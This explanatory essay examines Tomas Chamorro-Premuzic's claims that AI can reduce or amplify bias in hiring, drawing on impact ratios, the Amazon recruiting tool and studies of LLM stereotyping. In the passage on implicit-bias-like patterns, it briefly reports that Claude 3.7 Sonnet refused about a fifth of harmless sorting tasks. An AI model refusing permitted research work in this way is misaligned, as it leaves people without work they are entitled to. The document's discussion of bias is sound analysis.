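# Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic on AI, human bias and fairness in hiring

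## Who Chamorro-Premuzic is and how bias in hiring is measured

Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic is an organisational psychologist who writes about how employers choose people, especially leaders. He argues that an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from past human hiring decisions takes on the bias in them and can make it worse. He also argues that AI can still be fairer than human judges, provided its builders train it to predict how well a person will do the job rather than how much an interviewer will like them. Both claims appear in *Will AI Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring?* (2020), a reprint of an article he wrote for Harvard Business Review in 2019.

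Chamorro-Premuzic's claim about fairness compares algorithms with human interviewers; he does not hold that algorithms are free of bias. In an interview for McKinsey's *Why so many bad bosses still rise to the top*, he denied having much confidence in AI as such, and said that what confidence he has comes from being "very aware of human stupidity". An algorithm with visible flaws could therefore still support his claim if the interviewers it replaced were worse. Even an algorithm that appears unbiased would be little evidence for the claim unless someone had also measured the interviewers' bias.

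### Career and commercial interests

Chamorro-Premuzic grew up in Buenos Aires and started out in clinical psychology, working on severe antisocial behaviour. He told HRM, an Australian magazine for personnel managers, that after switching fields he "discovered narcissists and psychopaths exist in organisations, too". He is now professor of business psychology at University College London and Columbia University. In November 2025, Russell Reynolds Associates (2025), a firm that advises companies on choosing and developing executives, announced that he was joining as its first chief science officer. He currently holds that post, according to the firm's profile page, *Dr. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic*.

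Before that he spent more than a decade in the assessment and staffing business. From about 2013 he worked at Hogan Assessment Systems, which sells personality tests to employers, first as vice-president of research and innovation and from 2015 as chief executive. In 2018 he joined the staffing company ManpowerGroup as chief talent scientist, later becoming its chief innovation officer. He also co-founded Deeper Signals, which sells assessments of soft skills, and MyTrudy, a testing platform for job seekers. The Conference Board's *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, Ph.D* lists a third company, Metaprofiling.

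He has worked for some firms that sell assessments and founded others. While at Hogan, he helped create Leadership Span, the leadership model that Russell Reynolds, where he now works, owns. On a 2023 World Economic Forum podcast, he described human-resources staff as "the people we mostly deal with commercially and professionally".

None of this refutes him, and a psychologist inside a testing company probably sees more selection data than most academics do. But such a company gains whenever an employer stops trusting interviews and CVs, and outsiders may find its evidence hard to check. In *Why Do So Many Incompetent Men Become Leaders?* (2013), an article for Harvard Business Review, he wrote that men are consistently more arrogant, manipulative and risk-prone than women. His evidence was "our normative data" on thousands of managers in 40 countries. For this data, the article links to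 the Hogan Development Survey, a Hogan product, and it gives no figure for the size of the difference.

### Confidence and competence

The 2013 article was a reply to a run of books and articles that, as Salaman (2019) recounts, told women to acquire "masculine" traits to get ahead. He expanded it into a book with the same title in 2019. Two years earlier, in *The Talent Delusion*, he had argued for choosing people by data and not by intuition. *I, Human* (2023) turned to AI, and its fourth chapter, "Taming Bias", deals with prejudice. He takes a darker view of the technology there than in his writing on recruitment, arguing that AI is making people more distracted, more narcissistic and more biased. Even so, the Publishers Weekly review noted his suggestion that better data might let AI challenge biases instead of amplifying them, along with his warning that hiring algorithms can recreate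 a boss's racial prejudice. He had made the more hopeful argument before, in an article with the human-resources analyst Josh Bersin. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Brings Out the Worst and the Best in Us* summarised their view that AI tools can greatly reduce bias in hiring by screening for traits that affect performance.

All this rests on Chamorro-Premuzic's account of how people become leaders. In his 2013 article, he set aside three familiar explanations for the shortage of women in management (they are not capable, they are not interested, a glass ceiling stops them) and argued that it arises mainly because most people mistake displays of confidence for competence. Groups without a leader tend to elect someone self-centred and overconfident, and men rise because they show these traits more often than women. Yet arrogance makes people worse at leading, if leadership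 means building a team that performs well and getting its members to put the common interest first. By this reasoning, employers end up with too many men and too many bad leaders because the traits that get people chosen are nearly the opposite of those they need to lead well.

Modest, able men lose out as well. Chamorro-Premuzic told McKinsey that if employers ignored gender and looked only at the traits that make leaders effective, slightly more women than men would hold leadership posts. The evidence he offers for this strong prediction is uneven.

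The weakest evidence is a show of hands, which records one audience's beliefs rather than any employer's promotion decisions. In *Confidence trick?*, an extract from the 2019 book, Chamorro-Premuzic reported asking an audience at a programme for promising female leaders which ingredient of leadership talent mattered most according to science. Eighty per cent chose confidence, which he ranks below every other option on the list, including luck.

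He relies more heavily on a review by the psychologist Alice Eagly and colleagues, in which female managers did somewhat better than male ones at mentoring subordinates, communicating a vision and rewarding good work. In the 2013 article, he cautioned that women may have had to be better than men to become managers at all, in which case comparing existing managers would overstate the ability of women in general. He wrote that there was no way of knowing until women no longer faced that hurdle. *Men outnumber women in leadership because we mistake confidence for competence* (2019), a text adapted from the book, repeats the comparison without the caution.

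The same text cites a study in which male and female leaders wore badges that recorded what they did and said for weeks. The researchers found no difference in behaviour or performance between the sexes, yet the men were promoted much more often. This is good evidence of unfair treatment of women, but it fits the confidence theory badly. If the men had been promoted for acting more confident, the badges should have recorded a difference in behaviour. The study points instead to employers judging the same conduct differently depending on whether a man or a woman is responsible for it. Chamorro-Premuzic tends to treat the two faults as one, although hiding a candidate's gender might stop employers from applying this double standard but would not stop them from overvaluing confidence.

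### Bias, adverse impact and the impact ratio

Bias is a systematic difference in how groups are judged that does not reflect how well their members would do the job. An interviewer who marks women down for assertiveness he admires in men is biased. A scoring rule that gives points for bluster is also biased if men bluster more than women and bluster doesn't help anyone do the job. Bias is hard to demonstrate because that requires some knowledge of how rejected candidates would have performed, and the employer never sees them work.

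Adverse impact is much easier to observe. A selection method has adverse impact when it passes one group at a markedly lower rate than another, whatever the employer intended (American lawyers usually say "disparate impact"). The standard measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the pass rate of the group with the highest rate. If 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass a test, the impact ratio for women is 45% divided by 60%, or 0.75.

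- Men's pass rate: 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60
- Women's pass rate: 45 ÷ 100 = 0.45
- Impact ratio for women: 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is the usual warning sign, so this test would attract attention. If three more women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

Calculating the impact ratio requires the number of applicants as well as the number selected, but public discussion often leaves out the applicants. In his McKinsey interview, Chamorro-Premuzic gives the example of a company whose algorithm nominates men for leadership 80 per cent of the time, which he blames on the sexism of the system that supplied the training data. He may well be right, but the 80 per cent figure isn't enough to tell. If the algorithm picked 40 men and 10 women from a pool of 100 men and 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.25, which is very poor. If the pool held 160 men and 40 women,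 the same 50 nominations give a ratio of exactly 1. The company would still have to ask why so few women were in the pool, but that question concerns an earlier stage.

A low ratio is a warning, but it does not by itself prove unfair treatment. The gap may be due to chance, especially when the groups are small. With 100 people in each group, luck alone would produce a gap as wide as 60 passes against 45 less than one time in twenty. With 20 in each group, 12 passes against 9 give the same ratio of 0.75, but luck often produces a gap of that size. The applicants may also differ in a skill the job requires, perhaps because the employer advertised in places that reached experienced men and inexperienced women. The test may also measure something the work demands, such as the strength to carry a person out of a burning building. Somebody has to examine the job and the test before calling the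 result unfair.

A good ratio doesn't clear an employer either. A lottery would pass every group at about the same rate without measuring talent. Pooled figures can also hide unequal pass rates in individual jobs. If 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass for one job, and the numbers are reversed for a second, the company's ratio is a perfect 1 overall but a failing 0.5 for each job. Something like this seems to happen in practice. The recruitment blog post placementist's *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study [debunk]* describes a 2026 Stanford paper on pymetrics, a game-based hiring test. The pooled results passed the usual screen, but when the researchers split them into 1,746 positions, the results for about 11 per cent of those positions worked against Black applicants.

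American practice in this area is based on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Under the guidelines, an employer whose test has adverse impact can defend it by showing that it relates to the job and that the business needs it. However, the US government's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to the Justice Department's summary, the office objected that holding employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent puts pressure on them to discriminate by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Act, plans to withdraw its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the commission projects a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January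 2027.

Withdrawal would remove the official method, but employers could still be sued for disparate impact. Congress wrote that liability into statute in 1991, as the law firm Constangy points out in Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), and some states are adding their own rules on testing AI for discriminatory outcomes. The firm advises employers to keep auditing their results.

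### Validity and the training target

Equal pass rates are of little use to an employer if the test picks the wrong people, so a selection method also needs validity, which is how well its scores predict later job performance. Psychologists usually give validity as a correlation from 0, where scores don't predict performance at all, to 1, where they predict it perfectly, though no real method comes close to 1.

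Chamorro-Premuzic sometimes uses a looser measure. In The Naked Scientists' *Recruiting using AI* (2022), he said it is possible to predict job performance or fit with "70 or 75%" accuracy. How useful that is depends on how many applicants would have succeeded anyway. If half of them would do well, 75 per cent is a real gain over the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. But if three-quarters would do well, an employer could reach 75 per cent by accepting everyone. A correlation is harder to inflate in this way, because predicting the same result for every applicant does not raise it.

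Validity also has a weakness, because somebody must first decide what counts as performance. Researchers often use managers' ratings. If the managers favour confident men, a test that also favours confident men will predict the ratings well and so look valid.

The same difficulty arises with an algorithm's training target, which is the outcome it learns to predict, such as a manager's rating or the sales a person went on to make. Chamorro-Premuzic's whole case depends on the choice of target. He says the "critical factor" is that employers find real performance data to train on, and he defines performance broadly, as what an individual contributes to the organisation. That is feasible for some jobs, but on the World Economic Forum podcast he described a paradox of management: the more skilled and better paid the work, the harder it is to know whether someone is doing it well. He said it is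 easy to tell with an Uber driver and not so easy with a management consultant or a chief executive. He is most critical of how leaders are chosen, but by his own account those are the jobs where a trustworthy training target is hardest to find.

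## How algorithms take on human prejudice

Employers without a trustworthy measure of performance usually rely on managers' opinions of their staff. Chamorro-Premuzic's account of how prejudice gets into software begins with those opinions. Some managers rate people unfairly, and the employer later gives their ratings to a developer as examples of good and bad employees. The developer trains an algorithm to predict the ratings, so it searches CVs, test answers or recorded interviews for anything that tends to go with a high one. If managers underrate women, low ratings will go with being a woman and with any proxy for it (information that reveals gender indirectly, such as a career gap). The employer then applies the pattern to every applicant, including thousands of people the original managers would never have met.

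In the 2019 article, Chamorro-Premuzic wrote that an AI taught to predict job interviewers' ratings "will not just emulate, but also exacerbate, human bias". In Fast Company Middle East's *Is AI bad for diversity?*, he and Katarina Berg, Spotify's chief human resources officer, argue that teaching an AI to recognise a traffic light is fairly safe, but that far more subjectivity enters when a manager labels a person "high-performing". Some employees with that label did excellent work and others merely impressed the boss, and the algorithm learns from both. In January 2026 he wrote in Fast Company that tools trained on past hiring and promotion data "mirror the demographic preferences of past decision-makers", according to the extract in Briefly's *The surprising ways AI could reduce bias at work*.

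The account depends on managers being unfair in the same direction. If one manager underrates women and another underrates men by the same amount, their errors roughly cancel and the algorithm has little bias to learn. The data must also contain some trace of gender, though CVs usually contain plenty.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The 2019 article referred to recent news stories about AI harming women, without naming any. The best known was a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh built 500 models to score applicants from one to five stars. The models were for particular jobs and locations, and the team taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The models learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from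 men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not rating men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to ignore the offending terms, but had no guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

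The case fits Chamorro-Premuzic's account imperfectly. Dastin does not report what outcome the models were learning to predict. They may have reproduced the decisions of recruiters who unfairly rejected women, or they may have favoured CVs that resembled the mostly male applications they were trained on, which could happen even if every past decision had been fair. The tool also often recommended unqualified people and returned results "almost at random", so Amazon had reason to drop it regardless of any bias against women.

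### Why copying can make bias worse

An algorithm that copies managers' ratings exactly is as biased as the managers, as an invented example shows. Suppose men and women are equally able, and managers rate men accurately but rate every woman 0.3 standard deviations too low (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). The employer sets a bar that admits the top 10 per cent of men, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the men's average. A woman has to be 1.58 standard deviations above average to reach it, and only 5.7 per cent of women are. The algorithm therefore passes 5.7 per cent of women, the same share as the managers' own ratings would.

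A human recruiter with the same bias as the algorithm might also be inconsistent, adding random error with as much spread as ability itself. Scores would then spread 1.41 times as widely, so the fixed penalty of 0.3 would matter less, and 6.8 per cent of women would pass when 10 per cent of men do. The recruiter is equally prejudiced, but the random error lets a few more women pass.

In a third, worse case, the algorithm sees only a CV, which explains half the variation in ability, and can tell which applicants are women. Because a CV is limited evidence, the algorithm predicts close to average ability for most people. It still takes the full 0.3 off every woman's score, and because the scores are bunched together, that penalty moves more women below the bar.

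| Who judges | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Biased, inconsistent recruiter | 10% | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| Algorithm that copies the biased ratings exactly | 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| Algorithm that predicts the biased ratings from a CV | 10% | 4.4% | 0.44 |

Inconsistency is a poor way to protect women because it also lets in weaker candidates. The men the inconsistent recruiter admits average 1.24 standard deviations above the mean in ability, compared with 1.75 for those the exact copy admits.

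Biased algorithms do more harm when many employers use the same one. If an applicant has an even chance with each of three employers who judge independently, all three will reject her one time in eight. If all three use the same algorithm and it always gives them the same answer, they will all reject her half the time. This matters more now that employers use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, to read and rank applications. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared hiring decisions by LLMs from ten providers and found a shared bias that human employers, who vary widely from firm to firm, had not shown. With the LLMs, the rate of systemic exclusion, meaning rejection across the market, ranged from 12.2 per cent for the least affected demographic group to 21.7 per cent for the most affected.

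Laboratory evidence suggests that an algorithm can be more biased than the people whose judgements it learns from. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments from University College London with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a convolutional neural network, a program that recognises images, on those answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as sad.

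The researchers traced the jump to noise in people's answers. People had judged 63 per cent of the sets correctly, so the network often could not predict their answers with confidence, and in those cases "sad" was slightly more likely to match. To check, the researchers retrained the network on correct labels, after switching enough of them to create a bias of 3 percentage points towards "sad", and it reproduced the 3-point bias. When trained on random labels with the same bias, it labelled every set "sad". Managers' ratings of staff are surely noisier than correct labels, though how much noisier will vary by job. The experiment also forced a choice between two answers, and a system that ranks applicants on a scale would not exaggerate a bias in quite the same way.

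A new group, who gave their own answer to each set before seeing the network's, also shifted towards "sad". They gave that answer 49.9 per cent of the time at the start and 61 per cent by the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead did not shift in this way, partly because they deferred less. Participants changed their minds in 11 per cent of disagreements with a person, compared with 33 per cent with the AI. In a separate task, estimating the movement of dots, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate. But participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

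The experiment closest to hiring used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85 per cent of the time. Participants who had looked at these images became more likely to pick a white man from six faces as the probable financial manager, while those who had looked at abstract patterns did not. The participants were not choosing an employee, so the size of the effect on real recruiters is unknown. If the effect carries over, a manager who spends a year reading biased shortlists may give more biased ratings, which the next version of the algorithm will learn from. Chamorro-Premuzic worries more broadly that AI might amplify harmful human tendencies, and Leavy (2023), in *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic*, interviewed him about six of them.

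### Using AI to find out who is excluded

In their Fast Company Middle East article, Berg and Chamorro-Premuzic propose that if algorithms pick up prejudice from an organisation's records, an employer can also use them to look for it. Software could check whether colleagues use more negative or aggressive words with minority employees. Email metadata (who writes to whom, and when) could show whether those employees are missing from the networks where decisions get made and whether they wait longer for replies. They think algorithms could even learn to spot passive-aggressive remarks and offensive euphemisms.

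I would expect some of this to work.

Reply times are easy to measure, and they don't depend on anyone being willing to complain. But Berg and Chamorro-Premuzic describe what such tools could do and report no trial of them. A slow reply can also have an innocent cause, such as a different time zone or a less urgent job.

The more serious objection is privacy. To detect hostile language, an employer has to scan messages between staff, and to compare groups, it has to link those messages to each person's race, gender or disability. The people the analysis should help are watched most closely, and if a team has only one Black member, averaging the results by race doesn't hide that person's identity. Metadata is less intrusive than the text of messages, but it still shows who talks to whom. Berg and Chamorro-Premuzic call for strict regulation and ethical guidelines in general terms, but do not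 discuss employees' consent.

Employers can also reuse the data they collect. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* describes a lawsuit by Meta employees who allege that the company tracked their keystrokes, computer activity and use of AI, scored their productivity and used the scores to decide whom to lay off. They say this most affected people on medical or parental leave. The alleged tracking was not meant to detect exclusion, but employees who have read about the case have good reason to ask who else will see a map of their email. An employer could partly address this concern by having an outside body do the analysis and report only on large groups, but this would miss the small teams where one person may be most isolated.

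### Stereotypes that nobody taught

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs would form stereotypes about groups that do not exist. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, adapted a game that psychologists had run with people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city on filling jobs, from doctor and lawyer to childcare aide and janitor. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one applicant, learns at once whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so. The player is not told that every applicant has the same 90 per cent chance of success in every job.

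The researchers sorted the jobs into four types and measured how concentrated each group was in its own type. On their scale, 0 means every group is spread evenly across the four types, and 2 means each group is confined to one. A group split equally between two types would score 1. Random hiring scores about 0.25, since 40 hires are never spread perfectly evenly. Human players scored 0.84. The leading LLMs averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83.

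The other leading models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-R1. Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than their predecessors, even though they do better on a standard bias test that uses one question at a time. This trend matters because newer models have since come out. When the work reached the news in July 2026, the newest models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Tech Brew.

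The models seem to have drawn conclusions too early. One Aima doctor's failure was enough to make a model avoid choosing Aimas as doctors, so it never collected the evidence that would have corrected it. In most cases, the models assigned the groups to different jobs from one run to the next, which suggests that they were not drawing on associations with the invented names. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception, because its assignments were much more alike across runs when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The names or the order of the list may have influenced those assignments.

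This result is awkward for Chamorro-Premuzic because the models learned from real success and failure, which he recommends using instead of human opinion. An employer who looked only at performance would have noticed nothing wrong, since nine in ten hires from each group succeeded.

It is uncertain how often this would happen in real hiring. In a report for MIT Technology Review, reproduced by Fast Feed, Michelle Kim points out that a model screening CVs gets no immediate feedback on whether a hire worked out. The game also gave the models only the job and each candidate's group. When Wu and colleagues had the models assign refugees to Canadian cities, most sorted less by ethnicity if they were given each person's age and education. Supplying hair colour and tattoo shape reduced the sorting by less. In the hiring game, asking the models to be fair had limited effect, but a bonus for hiring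 from groups they had not yet tried in a type of job made almost all of them sort by group less than random hiring would.

LLMs and people also differ in their answers to ordinary survey questions. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave both the same descriptions of job candidates. The LLMs resembled American respondents in how they weighed education and occupation. But the LLMs were less likely to hire men than women, and two of them, Llama and Mistral, were more likely to hire African Americans than white people. The human respondents showed no significant preference by gender or between these racial groups. People can hide a prejudice in a survey that they would act on at work, so the comparison may make them look less biased than they are. Even so, the LLMs' preference for women is not a copy of the prejudice that Chamorro-Premuzic describes.

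### Stereotypes behind acceptable answers

An LLM may also give an acceptable answer while handling the question in a stereotyped way. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for this by adapting the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. People tend to be slower when a pairing, such as women with careers, goes against a familiar association. Lee, of Washington University in St. Louis, and Lai, of Rutgers, tested reasoning models, which are LLMs that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Instead of time, the researchers measured the length of that writing in tokens, the fragments of words that LLMs read and write.

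In one of the ten tests, the researchers told a model to put men's names under "family" and women's under "career", then gave it a name such as Steve to sort. In the comparison version, the pairings were reversed to match the stereotype. In most tests, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B used more tokens when the pairings went against the stereotype, and o3-mini used 53 per cent more on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the other model tested, used more tokens on race and gender when the pairings matched the stereotype. It also refused about a fifth of all the tasks.

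The study measured extra effort by the models, which is not the same as discrimination, and it did not measure hiring outcomes. All five models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, so the measure picks up any unfamiliar combination, prejudiced or not. A model's written reasoning is also not a dependable record of how it reaches its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which deleting half of the reasoning barely hurt performance.

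*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) offers more direct evidence by examining the internal signals that Gemma and Llama models use to represent expertise. In a hiring task, these signals differed between demographic groups, although hiring rates did not differ significantly. Changing the signals changed whom the models hired, so the difference could affect decisions in some other task. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering cut implicit bias by up to 91 per cent in some settings, though results varied by model and type of bias.

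### How accurate the mirror is

"Mirror" is a reasonable word for an algorithm that an employer trains on its own managers' ratings, though, as Chamorro-Premuzic adds, the reflection can be worse than the original. For LLMs the word is misleading. They do absorb human prejudices from text, but they can also be biased in directions that the people they are compared with are not, and in the hiring game they had no prejudice to reflect. The word also encourages the belief that fair records will produce a fair system. An employer could find nothing unfair in ten years of hiring decisions and still install an LLM that starts sorting applicants by group after a few disappointing hires. To catch that, the employer would have to keep checking the LLM's decisions after putting it to work.

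## Whether an algorithm can be built to ignore gender and race

Chamorro-Premuzic thinks employers can use AI without waiting for managers to become fair. He recommends that they train the algorithm to predict real performance, keep gender and race out of its calculations, put every candidate through the same recorded interview, and test the results for bias and adverse impact. He set out most of this in the 2019 article and added the testing in his 2022 interview with The Naked Scientists. The order matters because no later step can repair an algorithm that has learned to predict the wrong thing.

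### Predicting performance instead of approval

Because managers' ratings reflect their prejudices, Chamorro-Premuzic would train algorithms on "relevant and objective outcomes". Sales, promotions and length of service are obvious candidates because most employers already record them, but none depends on talent alone. If a company gives its men the richer sales territories, a man might bring in £1.2 million a year and an equally skilled woman £1 million. An algorithm trained on those figures would learn to rank CVs like his higher. If women keep leaving a department because its head bullies them, an algorithm trained to predict who will stay would learn to rank women lower. Both algorithms would be biased even though the records are accurate and no manager has misjudged anyone's work.

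Promotion is the worst of these targets because managers decide who gets promoted. In Interactions' *Unlocking Employee Potential with AI*, a podcast interview, Chamorro-Premuzic said that algorithms trained to predict who gets promoted had tended to pick middle-aged white men. In his view, the algorithms had revealed an existing bias, as an X-ray would, and were not themselves biased. That is a fair defence of software used to study a company's past promotions, but if the company uses the same software to choose its staff, a woman applying for a job is still put at a disadvantage.

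In *AI is reinventing hiring*, the MIT professor Emilio Castilla argues that employers must fix how they define and reward merit before they automate anything. Otherwise, he writes, algorithms will reproduce any remaining unfairness. He wants employers to ask who defines merit and whose career paths they reward. He also warns that a ranking with the authority of data science is harder to challenge than a manager's opinion. Castilla writes about employers in general and does not mention Chamorro-Premuzic.

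Chamorro-Premuzic and Castilla disagree less than they seem to. In People Matters' *Should we worry about AI...or about humans?*, Chamorro-Premuzic said that an X-ray of an organisation would reveal a gap between how successful people are and what they contribute. If that gap is wide, records of success are a poor target for training an algorithm, which is Castilla's point. Castilla also thinks AI could help employers find their faulty assumptions. They disagree on whether employers should use AI to hire in the meantime. Chamorro-Premuzic also suspects that much of the opposition to AI comes from people who contribute little and fear exposure, but that doesn't answer an objection like Castilla's.

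An employer can sometimes correct the target. If the men's territories normally yield 20 per cent more, dividing each person's sales by their territory's usual yield makes the two salespeople equal again. This works only if someone has measured the advantage. Few companies record who got the helpful mentor or the project that was bound to succeed, and those advantages probably matter most in the senior jobs that interest Chamorro-Premuzic.

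### Withholding gender and race

Chamorro-Premuzic argues for hiding gender because people struggle to ignore it. In the 2019 article, he imagines a well-meaning man interviewing a woman and telling himself not to think about her gender. The harder the man tries, the more he thinks about it, and he ends up distracted or overcompensating. Chamorro-Premuzic told People Matters that training doesn't solve this, because the brain "can never un-know what somebody looks like", but a developer can simply leave gender out of the data.

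Other information may reveal a candidate's gender or race even if the algorithm is given neither. Suppose 10 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women have a career gap. A tool that rejects everyone with a gap and passes everyone else would pass 90 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women, even without data on gender.

- Men's pass rate: 100% − 10% = 90%
- Women's pass rate: 100% − 40% = 60%
- Impact ratio for women: 60 ÷ 90 = 0.67

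The ratio is well below 0.8, although gender was never an input. Castilla writes that some real tools have penalised gaps in this way, and that this has particularly harmed mothers. Deleting the gap from the data may not be enough, because the dates of each job still show it. Part-time work, choice of degree and even favourite verbs (as Amazon found) also carry some information about gender. Each clue may be weak, but a program that combines dozens of them can often make a good guess at someone's gender.

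Hiding gender can also create a new error. Suppose that 40 of 100 female applicants and 10 of 100 male applicants have a career gap, and that most of those women took time out for children. Of the applicants without a gap, 60 per cent would do the job well, as would 60 per cent of the women with one, but only 30 per cent of the men with one. Together, 27 of the 50 people with gaps, or 54 per cent, would do well. A tool that cannot tell men from women will mark all 50 down from 60 to 54, including the 40 women, who deserve no penalty. A tool that knew each applicant's gender could avoid the mistake, but discrimination law generally forbids scoring men and women by different rules.

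Chamorro-Premuzic's closest answer to the problem of proxies is to judge people on qualities that don't vary much between groups. He told The Naked Scientists that most people with degrees from Oxford or Harvard come from rich families, whereas people of any class can be curious, conscientious or ambitious. For race, at least, some evidence supports him. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists average differences between Black and white people's scores on common selection tests. White people score 0.79 standard deviations higher on cognitive ability, while Black people score 0.07 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness.

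If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff on the ability test is set so that half of white applicants pass, about 21 per cent of Black applicants will pass. The Black pass rate is then 0.43 times the white pass rate, compared with about 0.95 times for conscientiousness. An employer who selects on conscientiousness instead loses little predictive accuracy, because average validity in studies from this century is 0.23 for ability tests and 0.21 for conscientiousness.

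Chamorro-Premuzic expects women to score higher on average on the traits he values in leaders. An algorithm could therefore ignore gender, as he wants, and still pass women at a higher rate than men. This would be adverse impact, but it would not be bias if those traits make people better leaders.

Kerry Mackereth, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in TechHQ's *New study says AI recruitment tools don’t solve interview bias* that gender and race are inseparable from our ideas of what makes a good employee. For example, an employer who looks for "leadership presence" may have learned what it looks like from a succession of white men.

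### Scoring recorded interviews

Chamorro-Premuzic's case for standardising interviews is strong. He told Interactions that a job interview is like a first date, with people on their best behaviour, and that interviewers rarely prepare properly because most believe they are natural judges of character. A structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same questions and is scored by the same rules, leaves less room for both problems. Sackett and colleagues put its average validity at 0.42, the highest of any method they reviewed, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

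The figure of 0.42 comes from the team's 2022 review, which revised a well-known 1998 estimate of 0.51. Employees usually vary less than applicants because the weakest applicants were never hired, and this makes a test look less predictive than it is. Researchers adjust for this, but earlier reviews applied large adjustments to many studies that did not need them. The 0.42 is also an average. Sackett and colleagues estimate that validity lies between 0.18 and 0.66 in the middle 80 per cent of settings, so a badly designed structured interview may be no better than a typical chat.

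Chamorro-Premuzic would go further and have software score recorded videos of candidates, using their words, voices, body language and "microexpressions" (fleeting facial movements). He called it "safe to assume" that automating interviews would reduce bias and improve accuracy. The evidence for structured interviews doesn't establish this. When Sackett and colleagues published their paper, there wasn't yet enough research to compare automated video interviews with older methods.

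In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) ran one of the more careful tests. They recorded mock interviews with 1,073 people and trained algorithms to predict five personality traits from the videos. Some algorithms learned from the candidates' self-descriptions, and others from ratings by people who watched the videos. The researchers then tested each algorithm on a different sample of people, who had answered different questions. Scores from the algorithms trained on viewers' ratings correlated with new viewers' ratings at 0.37. For the algorithms trained on self-descriptions, the correlation was only 0.07.

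The approach therefore worked best when the software learned to imitate human impressions, which Chamorro-Premuzic says it should not do. The scores were also more consistent for some traits than for others. When 99 people took the interview twice, their two scores for extraversion correlated at 0.70, but those for emotional stability at only 0.23. The study did not measure job performance. Scores from the algorithms trained on viewers' ratings correlated with high-school grades at up to 0.22, but did not correlate reliably with college grades.

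Candidates' words mattered far more than their facial movements. For agreeableness, emotional stability and openness, words accounted on average for at least 80 per cent of the weight in the algorithms. For conscientiousness, facial expression and head position accounted for only 9 per cent. An employer could probably drop the visual data and lose little. However, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* that the speech recognition used to produce transcripts can be less accurate for some demographic groups. In the earlier study, longer answers raised the score for conscientiousness, so a transcript that missed words because of a speaker's accent could lower it.

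In a newer study, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used AI to infer personality from photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates. The inferred traits predicted pay, career moves and the rank of the graduates' business schools about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* describes several possible explanations, including genes that affect both face and temperament, and how others perceive a person. If others' perceptions explain the link, an algorithm that selects by face will repeat the treatment that people with such faces already receive. Race also predicts pay, but that is not a reason to hire by it. Guenzel and colleagues warn of statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by the average for people who resemble them.

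Readings from video can also depend on things that have nothing to do with the candidate. Computer science students at the University of Cambridge built a demonstration tool, the Personality Machine, whose scores change radically with lighting, clothing and background. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting found a similar problem in a commercial product in 2021, when wearing glasses lowered an actor's score for conscientiousness.

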